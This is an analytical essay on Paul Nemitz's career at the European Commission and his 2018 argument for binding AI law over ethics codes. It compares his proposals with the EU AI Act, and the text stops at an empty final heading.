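# Paul Nemitz and the case for binding AI law

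## Nemitz's work at the European Commission

Paul Nemitz (born 1962 in Bonn) is a German lawyer who worked until 2025 for the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. From 2011 he was the director whose staff handled the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on how companies and public bodies may use information about people. In 2018, by then an adviser, he published a paper arguing that enforceable law, not ethics codes alone, must govern AI that touches fundamental rights or democracy. The EU has since enacted such a law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Nemitz matters to AI law as an advocate rather than as a writer of the AI Act, and he had already seen the GDPR through from draft to adoption.

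### Posts and dates

Nemitz studied law at Hamburg University and passed the state examinations for the judiciary. According to *Paul Nemitz*, a speaker page from the Applied Machine Learning Days (AMLD) conference, he also briefly taught constitutional law and the law of the sea as an assistant, and took a master's degree in comparative law in Washington on a Fulbright grant. At the Commission he worked in the Legal Service, for which he argued cases before the EU courts, and in the private office of Poul Nielson, the commissioner for development aid. He also held posts in the departments for trade, transport and maritime affairs.

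None of this had much to do with computers. The long bibliography in College of Europe's *Paul Nemitz* covers shipping subsidies, fisheries policy and state aid to railways before data protection. It also includes a *Der Spiegel* report of 15 March 2005 that he would be the next economics minister of Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany. He did not get the post because the Social Democrat premier, Heide Simonis, failed to form a government.

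In 2011 Nemitz became director for fundamental rights and Union citizenship in DG JUST, the Commission's Directorate-General for Justice and Consumers. His responsibilities included data protection and, according to IAPP's *Paul Nemitz*, a profile from the privacy professionals' association, children's rights and the free movement of people. He became principal adviser in the same department in April 2017 and retired in 2025, though many older profiles online still list him as a serving official. Tech Policy Press' more recent *Paul Nemitz* describes him as a visiting professor in Bruges, at the College of Europe, whose seminar for postgraduates covers data protection law and AI.

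### How the EU makes law, and where a director fits in

Nearly every EU law starts as a proposal from the Commission. A department drafts the text, and the commissioners, who are political appointees, adopt it together. The proposal then goes to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Both can amend it, and it becomes law only if they approve the same wording. In Parliament, a committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft the committee's amendments and later negotiate with the Council on Parliament's behalf.

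A director works on the Commission's side of this process. A director-general leads each department and answers to a commissioner. Below the director-general are several directorates, each made up of smaller units. The director in charge of a file supervises the drafting, defends the text against other departments and national officials, and advises the commissioner on which changes to accept. A director has no vote at any stage but has real influence, especially over the first draft, because everyone afterwards argues about wording that the director's staff chose.

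From April 2017 Nemitz was a principal adviser, a senior rank that usually comes without a directorate to run. *Paul F. Nemitz*, a CV on European Commission letterhead, describes the post as adviser to the director-general. He could therefore persuade people, but he no longer had a team that drafted laws. A different department, the one for digital policy, produced the AI Act.

### The making of the GDPR

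The EU's 1995 data protection law was a directive, which each country turned into its own statute, and companies could exploit the differences. The Commission published its plan to replace the directive in November 2010, before Nemitz arrived. Viviane Reding of Luxembourg, commissioner for justice since February 2010, was politically responsible for the plan. She backed a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and won the college of commissioners' approval for it. The Commission published the proposed regulation on 25 January 2012.

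The proposal then went to Parliament, where the rapporteur was Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green. Agence Europe's *Vote postponed after 3133 personal data amendments introduced* (2013) gives 3,133 amendments for Albrecht's draft report and more than 670 for a companion directive on police data, which had a different rapporteur. The total of about 3,800 is probably the source of the often-repeated "nearly 4,000". *Data protection series* (2013), from the digital rights network EDRi, gives a count above 4,000. According to Greens/EFA's *Respect My Privacy* (2013), many of the amendments closely resembled texts that companies with a financial interest in data were promoting.

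The committee postponed its vote from April to October 2013. Between those dates, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of American mass surveillance. Greens/EFA, Albrecht's own parliamentary group, credits the revelations with putting pressure on right and centre-right members who had been leaning the other way. The timing fits that account, though it comes from his allies. Albrecht negotiated the amendments down to a set of compromises with every other political group. Inside Privacy's *LIBE Committee Vote Completes Major Legislative Step* reports that the committee adopted all the compromises, which covered more than 80 articles.

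The full Parliament voted on the General Data Protection Regulation in March 2014. The member governments took until June 2015 to settle their position, and negotiators reached a deal that December. Parliament and Council signed the regulation on 27 April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018.

Reding had left the Commission in July 2014, a year before the governments agreed on anything, and a new commissioner, Věra Jourová, saw the file to its end. Nemitz was there for all of it, from the last months of drafting to the signature. That continuity is the best argument for giving him a large share of the credit. Against it, he had capable people working on the same file. Bruno Gencarelli led DG JUST's data protection unit, and Bonini (2025), in *Bruno Gencarelli nominated by EU Parliament*, gives Gencarelli responsibility for the Commission's data protection work during the decisive stages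 of the reform. (In July 2026 Gencarelli became a principal adviser in DG JUST too, according to The Brussels Times' *EU law expert appointed to drive future justice reforms in Brussels* (2026).)

Nemitz's official CV accurately describes him as "lead director for the reform". He ran the Commission's technical work on the GDPR, the most influential privacy law of the past decade. FutureLaw's *Paul Nemitz*, a speaker page for a conference in May 2026, calls him the "Godfather of the GDPR", but conference organisers have an incentive to inflate their speakers. "Godfather" suggests that the law was his idea or would not have existed without him, and the record supports neither claim. Reding made the political choice to propose the law, and Albrecht did the bargaining that got it through Parliament.

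The College of Europe also names him as lead director for the Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. The Commission proposed that directive in April 2018, a year after he had left the directorate, so as director he can only have worked on its preparation.

### Privacy Shield

Under EU law, companies can send personal data abroad without further safeguards only if the Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately. The Commission had relied since 2000 on Safe Harbour for transfers to the United States. Safe Harbour was a list of principles that American companies could sign up to. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student at the time, challenged Facebook's transfers after the Snowden revelations, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015.

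Nemitz led the negotiations for a replacement, which the Commission adopted in July 2016 as the EU-US Privacy Shield. Companies still certified their own compliance, but with stricter principles, and the US Federal Trade Commission could act against those that broke their commitments. Surveillance was the harder problem. The United States offered written assurances that its agencies would keep surveillance within limits, and an ombudsperson in the State Department to take complaints from Europeans.

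Privacy Shield lasted four years. Schrems sued again, and in July 2020 the Court struck it down as well. It found that the surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was neither independent of the US government nor able to give orders to the intelligence services. Europeans therefore had no effective remedy if an agency misused their data.

Nemitz was probably not responsible for most of this failure. The obstacle was American surveillance law, which no Commission official could rewrite, and more than 5,000 companies needed some legal basis for their transfers. Still, the Commission had accepted assurances where the Court wanted a right that a person could enforce. Nemitz himself would make a very similar complaint about AI ethics codes.

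### The hate speech code

The second deal of 2016 was a code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which the Commission announced on 31 May with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Nemitz led the negotiations with the companies. They promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours and remove illegal content, but faced no penalty for breaking the promise. Nemitz's later biographies list the code alongside the GDPR. The code is more awkward for him than the first deal because two years later he was arguing that self-regulation by these same companies could not protect democracy.

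The two positions are partly compatible. The code left the definition of hate speech to national criminal laws, which EU governments had agreed to align in 2008. Elected lawmakers had set the rules, and the companies were volunteering only to act on them faster. This defence is limited, however, because under the code a company moderator rather than a judge had to decide, within a day, whether a given post broke the law. EDRi and another digital rights group, Access Now, walked out of the Commission's talks with the companies over this.

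Civil society groups regularly tested the companies by sending them complaints. In the Commission's first published round, in late 2016, the companies reviewed 40% of the complaints within 24 hours. By 2020 they reviewed 90% in that time, a respectable result for a document without sanctions. By 2022 the figure had fallen to 64%, and the Commission could do little except publish it.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, changed the code's standing. It obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised version of the code under this law. Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check whether the largest platforms that sign keep their commitments, and the Commission can take the code into account when it judges whether a platform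 has met its legal duties. A voluntary code backed by an enforceable law is much more consistent with what Nemitz wrote in 2018 than the arrangement he negotiated.

### Party and campaign ties

Nemitz has always been open about being a Social Democrat. He sits on the media and internet policy committee of the board of Germany's Social Democratic Party (SPD). In 2017, while at the Commission, he published eleven theses on how German and European social democracy should renew itself.

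He is also a member of the general assembly of noyb (short for "none of your business"), the Vienna organisation that Schrems founded to enforce the GDPR through complaints and lawsuits. By noyb's own count, its cases have led to fines of €2 billion, many of them still under appeal. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he is one of 17 individual members of the assembly, as is Albrecht. The assembly meets every two years and appoints the executive board, which consists of Schrems and two others. The Auschwitz Institute's *Paul Nemitz* lists him as "Board or Trustee" of several organisations including noyb, which overstates his role there.

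Nemitz, the official who negotiated Privacy Shield, later joined the general assembly of noyb, whose founder had the agreement struck down. He joined before he retired, as noyb's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists him as a member as of December 2024. The same report includes a case in which the Commission's own microtargeted advertising turned out to be illegal. In 2025 noyb campaigned against the Digital Omnibus, a Commission package that would amend the GDPR and other laws. This doesn't make his arguments wrong, but it is a reason not to take them for the views of a neutral civil servant or of the Commission.

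### The German Data Ethics Commission

Nemitz did his most direct official work on AI for the German federal government. In July 2018 it appointed him and 15 other experts to a Data Ethics Commission to propose rules for data and algorithms. The other members included the president of the Federation of German Industries, the federal data protection commissioner and the head of the national consumer federation. Despite this mix of members, the commission delivered a consensus report in October 2019.

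Its centrepiece was a scale with five levels, which sorts algorithmic systems by how much harm they could do:

- Level 1 covers systems with little or no potential for harm, which need no special rules.
- On level 2, where some harm is possible, operators would have to meet transparency duties and publish a risk assessment, and authorities could check the system afterwards.
- Level 3 is for regular or significant potential for harm, and here the authorities might have to approve a system before anyone used it.
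- Level 4, for serious potential for harm, adds continuous supervision, for instance through a live technical connection to the regulator.
- On level 5 the potential for harm is intolerable, and the answer is a full or partial ban.

The members wanted the EU, rather than Germany alone, to write this into law through a regulation with general requirements for all algorithmic systems and more specific rules for particular sectors. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed eighteen months later, also sets stricter duties for riskier systems.

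Nemitz was one of sixteen members who agreed on the report by consensus, so their individual contributions can't be identified from it. But its position that ethical principles cannot replace regulation closely matches an argument he had published under his own name a year earlier. The members held that this was especially true where fundamental rights are at stake and an elected legislature has to take the central decisions. Two other members, the law professors Mario Martini and Christiane Wendehorst, later edited a legal commentary on the AI Act, for which Nemitz wrote the part on penalties.

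## The argument for law over ethics codes

Nemitz (2018) made his case for binding AI law in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece published that October in a journal of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. He asked which of AI's problems a democracy can leave to ethics, and which need rules that a parliament has passed and a court can enforce. He answered that whatever touches fundamental rights or important interests of the state needs law. His reasons concern who builds AI, how the internet turned out, what ethics codes lack and, most importantly for his argument, what constitutions reserve for parliaments.

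### Four kinds of power in the same hands

Nemitz starts with the companies that build AI. In 2018 he saw five in control of it: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon. Nemitz attributes four kinds of power to them:

- They have money, which buys start-ups and lobbyists. It also buys goodwill, because the companies fund journalism, civil society groups and academic research.
- They control the channels of public debate. No candidate can campaign without them, and Google and Facebook together were taking more than 80% of new advertising revenue, the kind of income that used to pay for newspapers.
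- They hold detailed personal profiles of almost everyone, which they use for profit and make available for surveillance and election campaigns.
- They dominate AI itself, especially the expensive work of turning research into products.

Nemitz argues that these powers add up. Rich companies and influential newspaper owners have long existed, but a company that funds the experts, hosts the debate, profiles the voters and builds the technology has a great deal of influence over how society regulates that technology.

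Nemitz's list of companies is out of date. It omits OpenAI, now one of the leading developers, which did not grow out of a search engine or a social network. A company can evidently become a leading developer without starting from all four kinds of power. This weakens Nemitz's account of who builds AI more than it weakens his case for law, since an AI system can wrongly deny someone a benefit no matter who made it.

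### The internet as a warning

Nemitz next argues that the internet went badly because the law was not applied to it. He traces Silicon Valley's attitude to law back to the youth movement of the 1960s, part of which wanted to withdraw from Washington's politics. His best-known example is John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of a digital rights group. In February 1996 Barlow issued "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace", in which he told governments that they "have no sovereignty where we gather". Barlow was defending individual freedom, but according to Nemitz, large companies later behaved as if the declaration were true. Google scanned books in conflict with copyright law, and Uber ignored transport rules. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about the takeover of WhatsApp.

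Law already existed in each of these examples, but companies broke it and authorities reacted late. In some areas legislators had helped the companies. On the day that Barlow dated his declaration, President Clinton signed an act that shields American platforms from most liability for what their users post. Green and Pham (2021), introducing the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, summarise an argument by the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen that law itself structured the ethical crises in tech. Nemitz partly accepts this, since he blames legislators as well as companies for the failure to assign responsibility. The lesson of the internet is then that law can be badly chosen or weakly enforced, and a new statute on AI could suffer from both problems.

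His main legal evidence is *Google Spain*, a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the Spanish data protection authority that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998, which announced a property auction to recover his long-since-settled social security debts. The authority let the newspaper keep the pages because a ministry had ordered the announcement, but it upheld the complaint against Google, which then challenged the decision in court.

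In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), Google argued before the CJEU that a search engine does not process personal data, because it handles everything on the internet without picking out personal information. Google added that even if it did process personal data, it had no knowledge of those data and no control over them. The court rejected both arguments. It held that collecting, indexing, storing and displaying personal data counts as processing, whether or not the software distinguishes them from other data. It also held that Google is the "controller", the party that data protection law holds responsible, because Google decides the purposes and means of the search engine.

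Nemitz reads Google's argument in *Google Spain* as a claim that automation should shield a company from any legal responsibility, and he takes the judgment to mean that "there cannot be such shielding". The Court decided less than that. It held that a company which decides why and how a machine handles personal data can't escape data protection law by pointing out that the machine doesn't distinguish personal data from other data. It did not rule on harm that involves no personal data, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer of an AI system and the hospital or bank that uses it. It also limited Google's duty to what fell within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and in 2019 it relied on that limit to spare search engines from checking for sensitive data before anyone complains. Nemitz himself leaves liability for AI open later in the same paper, which he would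 have had no reason to do if *Google Spain* had settled the matter.

### What ethics codes lack

Companies and public bodies were publishing many AI ethics codes and statements of principles at the time. Nemitz cites a count of ten codes from December 2017. In his contribution to *Technology Ethics in Action*, Ben Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which 2 appeared in 2014 and 16 in 2018. Almost none of the documents that *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) surveyed had the force of law.

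Nemitz objects to ethics codes because nobody elected the people who write them and nobody can enforce them. His argument depends on both points. An industry could write penalties for violations into its contracts, but the public would still have no say in the rules. A parliament can pass a resolution on AI, which has democratic backing but binds no company. Only a statute is both democratically backed and enforceable, and Nemitz calls this the core advantage of law over ethics where a few corporations hold so much power.

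Nemitz still sees a role for ethical principles, which can be "precursors of the law" and suggest what a later statute should contain. Inside companies, ethics can guide engineers and managers beyond what the law requires, provided that they first comply fully with the law. He also wants everyone in the AI ethics debate to disclose any money from interested companies. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen describes the market that worries Nemitz, a "virtue economy" in which university ethics labs are the suppliers and Big Tech is the buyer.

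### The principle of essentiality

Nemitz uses the principle of essentiality, which German courts have developed in most detail, to decide what belongs in law. In his version, parliament must legislate on any matter that is essential because it either concerns fundamental rights or is important to the state.

Usually this principle protects parliament against the government. One of Nemitz's examples is the 2016 ruling that British ministers could not begin Brexit without Parliament's approval. A company that writes its own ethics code is not part of the government, so his argument also requires that legislators must act when private technology threatens rights. Nemitz doesn't argue for this, but he could have cited the German Federal Constitutional Court's 1978 Kalkar decision. In that case, about a nuclear reactor, the court held that only the legislature could decide whether to allow nuclear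 power at all. If AI comes to run as much of society as Nemitz expects, the same rule could plausibly apply to it.

The principle doesn't require a new statute for every problem. Nemitz first asks whether existing law already deals with it adequately and proportionately, and his answer differs across his three examples.

**Liability for harm.** In 2018 Nemitz left open whether existing liability law was good enough, because a Commission expert group was due to study it. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the AI had caused the damage. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* notes that one committee called the proposal premature and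 unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) quotes its reason as "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

A companion proposal, the new Product Liability Directive, did become law. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, as Inside Privacy explains. It also lightens the burden of proof when a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024).

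This settles about half of the question. Someone injured by a defective robot will have a good claim against its manufacturer, but someone who loses money because a company carelessly used an AI system that had no defect will not, because the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) leaves liability for fault to national law. The withdrawn proposal would have helped people in the second situation.

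Nemitz thought that the processing of personal data needed no new law, because the GDPR already limited automated decisions and gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. The Court of Justice has since read these provisions broadly, ruling in December 2023 that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Nemitz's view has held up well so far, but it depends on the GDPR keeping its present strength, and the Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR.

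Nemitz found one clear gap in existing law. He knew of no law ensuring that people could tell whether they were arguing about politics with a human or a machine, and he considered that untenable in a democracy. He wanted a legal duty of disclosure, backed by sanctions, with the operators of major platforms also responsible for it. In September 2018, shortly before the paper came out, California's governor signed a law against deceptive bots in elections and sales.

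The EU's answer is Article 50 of the AI Act. It has applied since 2 August 2026, while penalties for high-risk AI are on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Labelling duties also apply to AI content that looks authentic (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Feleppa (2026), in *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more.

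Article 50 goes further than Nemitz asked by covering customer service bots as well as political ones. But its duties fall on the companies that make or use AI, not on the platforms where machines post. This is a serious omission for his purposes, because a foreign government that runs a thousand fake voters won't label them, and the platform is in the best position to notice them. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, but this falls short of the full transparency about machine speech that he wanted.

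### Too slow, too vague, bad for innovation

Nemitz says that he had heard all the arguments against AI law before, from opponents of data protection law.

A common objection to binding law is that technology changes faster than parliaments can legislate. Nemitz replies that parliaments can write technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or effects without naming a technology. His example is a tool from Facebook researchers in Paris that maps 5,000 points on a moving human body. The fashion industry could use it to match clothes to people, but body shapes and movements are so distinctive that it would probably also identify people from behind. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, so once software can recognise people by their build, data about their build become personal data without any change to the law's text.

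*Google Spain* supports him better on this point than on automation. The judges applied a 1995 directive to search engines, which appeared after it was published. However, the CJEU ruled in May 2014, four years after Costeja González complained in March 2010. Neutral wording means parliament doesn't have to rewrite the law, but the courts then take years to work out what it means. Such wording is also easier to achieve for a broad concept like personal data than for detailed safety rules. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

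Nemitz thinks engineers, who tend to complain that law is too vague, mistake it for code. People apply statutes and judges interpret them, so some openness is useful, and democratic compromise also produces it. The German judges in the Kalkar case made a similar point about the nuclear statute, whose open wording allowed safety requirements to rise with scientific knowledge. Nemitz adds that lobbyists attacked drafts of the GDPR as both too uncertain and too prescriptive, which he takes as proof that they wanted no law at all. The attacks don't prove this, because a long statute can easily be vague in one article and rigid in another.

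Nemitz also doesn't discuss the problems that vague laws can cause. Hildebrandt (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law*, likewise values law as text that people can interpret and contest, but counts legal certainty among law's basic aims. People have to be able to foresee the consequences of their actions. Without legal certainty, Hildebrandt warns, the rule of law could come to depend on the "ethical inclinations of those in power". A vague enough AI law would bring back the discretion that Nemitz dislikes in ethics codes.

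Nemitz argues that law changes the direction of innovation. Environmental law pushed industry to develop cleaner products, and he expected the GDPR to do the same for privacy. He also points to building codes, the approval of car models, and seat belts, which the car industry fought and which he credits with halving traffic deaths. These are good examples of worthwhile regulation, but they don't show that regulation has no downsides. In a 2022 working paper, the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones. Some of those apps may have had little value. Still, the harm to innovation looks real, and Nemitz would have done better to argue that the benefits of regulation outweigh it.

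### Who shapes the law

Nemitz concedes that binding law can suit the dominant companies. They are better placed than others to influence its content, and common rules can hold back new competitors. He makes this point only briefly, while noting that some of these companies, including Microsoft, had begun to call for AI legislation.

Corporate influence on legislation deserves more attention, because Nemitz's first premise makes the problem worse. If technology companies have the money and the access to legislators that he describes, they will use both to influence an AI statute. They did so with the GDPR, where many amendments closely resembled company texts. According to Green and Pham's summary, Viljoen regards law as contested in much the same way as ethics.

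Nemitz's best reply is that a parliament is a better place for this contest than a company. Amendments and votes are public, journalists can compare the amendments with lobbyists' drafts, and voters can remove the legislators responsible. Outsiders have no comparable power over a corporate ethics code. This is a good reason to prefer law, but not to assume that the law will restrain the companies that helped write it.

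### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Nemitz also questions the companies' motives, writing that by financing work on AI ethics they have delayed work on AI law "while pretending best intentions". Many scholars make this charge, known as ethics washing. Ryan Calo, an American law professor quoted in *Law Informs Code* (2022), warned that principles are no substitute for law and could delay it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi lists "ethics lobbying" among the risks of ethics codes. According to *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021), his remedy is clear and effective legislation.

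Nemitz gives no evidence that the funding delayed a law, and such evidence would be hard to find because nobody knows when the law would otherwise have come. There is better evidence that companies weakened the ethics guidelines. The Commission's expert group on AI spent months discussing "red lines", uses of AI that should be off limits. Corporate members then insisted that the term could not appear anywhere in the document, according to research that Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, cites in *Technology Ethics in Action*. Even so, the AI Act's preamble draws on the group's guidelines, so the group also did some of the preparatory work that Nemitz assigns to ethics.

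Bietti (2020), Nemitz's most relevant critic, accepts in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that ethics washing is on the rise but objects to "ethics bashing", which treats ethics and moral philosophy as if they amounted to ethics boards and corporate statements. The later version in *Technology Ethics in Action* names Nemitz. Bietti regards his sharp line between law and ethics as typical of legal positivism, the view that whether a rule is law is a separate question from whether it is morally good.

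Bietti argues that legislators do moral philosophy even if they don't admit it. For example, people who object to surveillance because it causes harm, such as discrimination, will want rules that reduce the harm, while people who think that secret monitoring fails to treat others with respect may want to ban it altogether. The two groups need different statutes. The principle of essentiality requires parliament to choose between them but doesn't determine which it should choose.

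This criticism is partly right. Nemitz uses "ethics" almost entirely for codes and company policies, and he says very little about moral reasoning. But he does care whether a law is just, because he wants every law to pass a test against fundamental rights. Nemitz and Bietti also reach similar conclusions about corporate ethics in practice. Bietti judges it by the standards of moral philosophy and finds that most of it is a façade. For example, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, which Bietti credits to political pressure after the death of George Floyd rather than to the company's ethics process.

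Ethics is also needed where the law is missing or bad, which Nemitz hardly discusses. As *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* notes, a principle of obeying the law is no help when the law is unethical. Engineers whose government lawfully orders an oppressive surveillance system need some other ground for refusing to build it. Nemitz could answer that fundamental rights are a higher form of law, but this only helps people in a working constitutional democracy.

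Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, has a different worry about the critics. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), he argues that blaming AI can let people overlook their own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody. Nemitz writes mainly about what companies and legislators owe the public, and much less about what users owe one another.

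## The rules proposed in 2018 and what the EU adopted

Nemitz ended his 2018 paper with proposals for an AI law. He firmly demanded some of them and presented others only as avenues "worth reflecting on". The AI Act later addressed many of the same subjects, but its rules usually applied to fewer systems. By then Nemitz was writing less about which laws to pass and more about whether anyone would enforce them.

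### Software that has to pass the tests for a law

Nemitz calls his general principle "rule of law, democracy and human rights by design". Programmers would have to work out at the start of a project how their program could affect all three, and build it to respect them. The GDPR already had a similar rule for privacy, called data protection by design. Nemitz compares programmers to architects, who have the building code in mind from the first sketch.

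Nemitz argues that AI will increasingly make or prepare decisions that people used to make according to rules. In his view, a program that applies rules to people serves the same function as a law, so it should meet the same requirements. A law must respect fundamental rights, come out of a legitimate procedure, fit with existing law, be clear enough, and be proportionate to its purpose.

The argument is most convincing when applied to public authorities. If a welfare office's software learns from old files to turn down people who have moved house often, it affects claimants in the same way as a legal rule, but no parliament has agreed to it. The principle is less helpful to programmers, because "democracy" does not give them specific requirements the way a building code specifies the width of a staircase. Somebody has to turn the principle into checks that people can carry out, and Nemitz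 tries to do this with impact assessments.

### Three levels of impact assessment

Nemitz wanted compulsory assessments at three levels. To illustrate all three, suppose the welfare office plans to buy software that scores claims and recommends which ones to refuse.

Parliament would go first, with experts studying what automated scoring does to claimants in general, ideally before any office uses it. Legislators would then decide whether the scoring affects essential interests and what law it needs. They might, for instance, allow software to approve claims but require an official to decide every refusal.

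European parliaments have assessed technology in this way since the 1970s. Nemitz contrasts them with the US Congress, whose Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995 because a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding it. He mistakenly writes that it closed under Reagan, who had left the White House more than six years earlier. The actual history is worse for his proposal, because legislators abolished their own source of advice, and a parliament that doesn't want to be informed can do the same to any assessment duty.

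The developer and the welfare office would be responsible for the second assessment. The GDPR already requires a risk study before some kinds of automated decision-making with personal data. Nemitz would extend this duty to effects on democracy, the rule of law and all fundamental rights, whether or not the system uses personal data. The developer would have to finish the study before selling the software and follow standards set by law. A public authority would check the result and punish violations. Because the state will use this software, the public could read the assessment. If the risk is high, the welfare office would have to carry out its own assessment and present a plan for reducing the risk.

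At the third level, a claimant could demand to know how the software works, what logic it follows and how its use affects their interests. Nemitz rejects the companies' claim that such explanations are impossible. Public authorities must give reasons for their decisions, so they can't use a program whose decisions nobody can explain. This is a good argument even if the companies are right about the technology, because an authority can buy simpler software instead. The argument is weaker against private companies, which often don't have to give reasons for their decisions.

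A Dutch case shows why the first level isn't enough. The Netherlands had a law authorising SyRI, a system that combined government data to find likely benefit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the risk model, so neither the judges nor the people SyRI flagged could check how the model worked.

### Illegal for a person, illegal for a machine

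Nemitz also suggested, as one option, a rule that any act illegal for a person is also illegal for an AI. The rule would ignore "subjective elements" of an offence, such as intent or negligence. He thought it would give developers clear guidance.

Nemitz's proposal that an act illegal for a human should also be illegal for an AI works at least for rules that don't depend on intent. EU law forbids indirect racial discrimination in housing regardless of the landlord's intent, so using a program that screens out one ethnic group is also illegal.

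Fraud is a harder case because in most legal systems it requires a false statement, a victim who relies on it and loses money, and an intention to deceive. A salesman who makes an honest mistake about the terms of an insurance policy may owe compensation, but he hasn't committed fraud. Without the intent requirement, a chatbot would commit fraud whenever a customer lost money by relying on one of its mistakes, so the law would treat it much more harshly than the salesman. Keeping the requirement would mean deciding whether a chatbot can intend anything, which is the question Nemitz wanted to avoid. His rule also doesn't settle who should pay.

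The rule would also miss some harms. A police officer may recognise a passer-by in the street, but a camera network that recognises every passer-by is a much greater threat to privacy. Lawmakers need separate rules for acts that become dangerous only when a machine does them to everyone.

The AI Act bans specific practices rather than setting a general rule like this. One ban comes close to Nemitz's idea, because it covers manipulative AI that causes significant harm even if the company did not intend the harm. Dealing with intent one offence at a time is slower than adopting his one-sentence rule, but it avoids the problem with fraud.

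His other model was the law on medicines. Manufacturers have to test a drug and get it approved before they sell it, then monitor its effects on patients for as long as it is on the market. Nemitz thought AI might need the same kind of rules, with variations for different fields.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has counterparts to most of these proposals, but they apply mainly to "high-risk" systems. The Act defines these systems partly through a list of uses, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions on welfare benefits.

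Article 27 is the closest match for the second level. Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe whom it will affect, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it and what happens if something goes wrong, and then report the results to a supervisory authority.

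The assessment required of the welfare office is roughly what Nemitz wanted, but in other respects the EU's rule is much narrower than his proposal. An ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants doesn't have to do the assessment. Developers must separately manage risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but nobody has to assess effects on democracy or the rule of law as such. The public sees only a summary, which public bodies enter in an EU database.

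Developers can also keep a listed system out of the high-risk category if they judge that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Nemitz specifically wanted the rules to cover AI that prepares decisions. The exception doesn't apply to software that profiles people, so most systems for scoring welfare claims should still count as high-risk.

Like the medicines model, the Act requires monitoring after a product goes on sale. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, and another article requires them to report serious incidents. The Act mostly leaves out the other half of the model, approval before sale. No authority approves welfare software before it goes on sale, because the developer checks its own product against the Act. Nemitz mentions Volkswagen, which cheated in official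 emissions tests, and a company that tests its own product has even less to stop it from cheating.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system from the list, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Our claimant could ask the welfare office what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. Nemitz also wanted people to learn how the system works and what logic it follows, and he did not limit the right to a list of uses. The GDPR fills part of this gap for automated decisions that use personal data.

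The Act contains nothing like the first level. The Commission has to review the list of high-risk uses and can add to it, but no parliament has to study a new technology before companies release it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act.

### Did Nemitz influence the Act?

These similarities don't show that Nemitz influenced the Act. The Commission's digital department drafted it, and the European Parliament had asked for legislation on robotics and AI in February 2017, twenty months before his paper appeared. Nemitz credits Parliament's resolution with the most elaborate plan so far for an EU agency that would certify and register AI in advance.

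The history of the three articles is also evidence against Nemitz's influence on them. The Commission's 2021 draft included neither the rights assessment nor the right to an explanation, and Parliament pushed for both in 2023. The draft did include monitoring after sale, but EU law already required that for medical devices.

The best evidence that Nemitz contributed to the EU's rules is indirect. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on its plans for AI, which cited the five-level risk scale of the German Data Ethics Commission. Nemitz was a member of the German body, so he had at least a small share in a document the European Commission took into account. He may have had more influence as an adviser in DG JUST, but a paper he marked as his personal opinion can't establish that.

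### From making law to enforcing it

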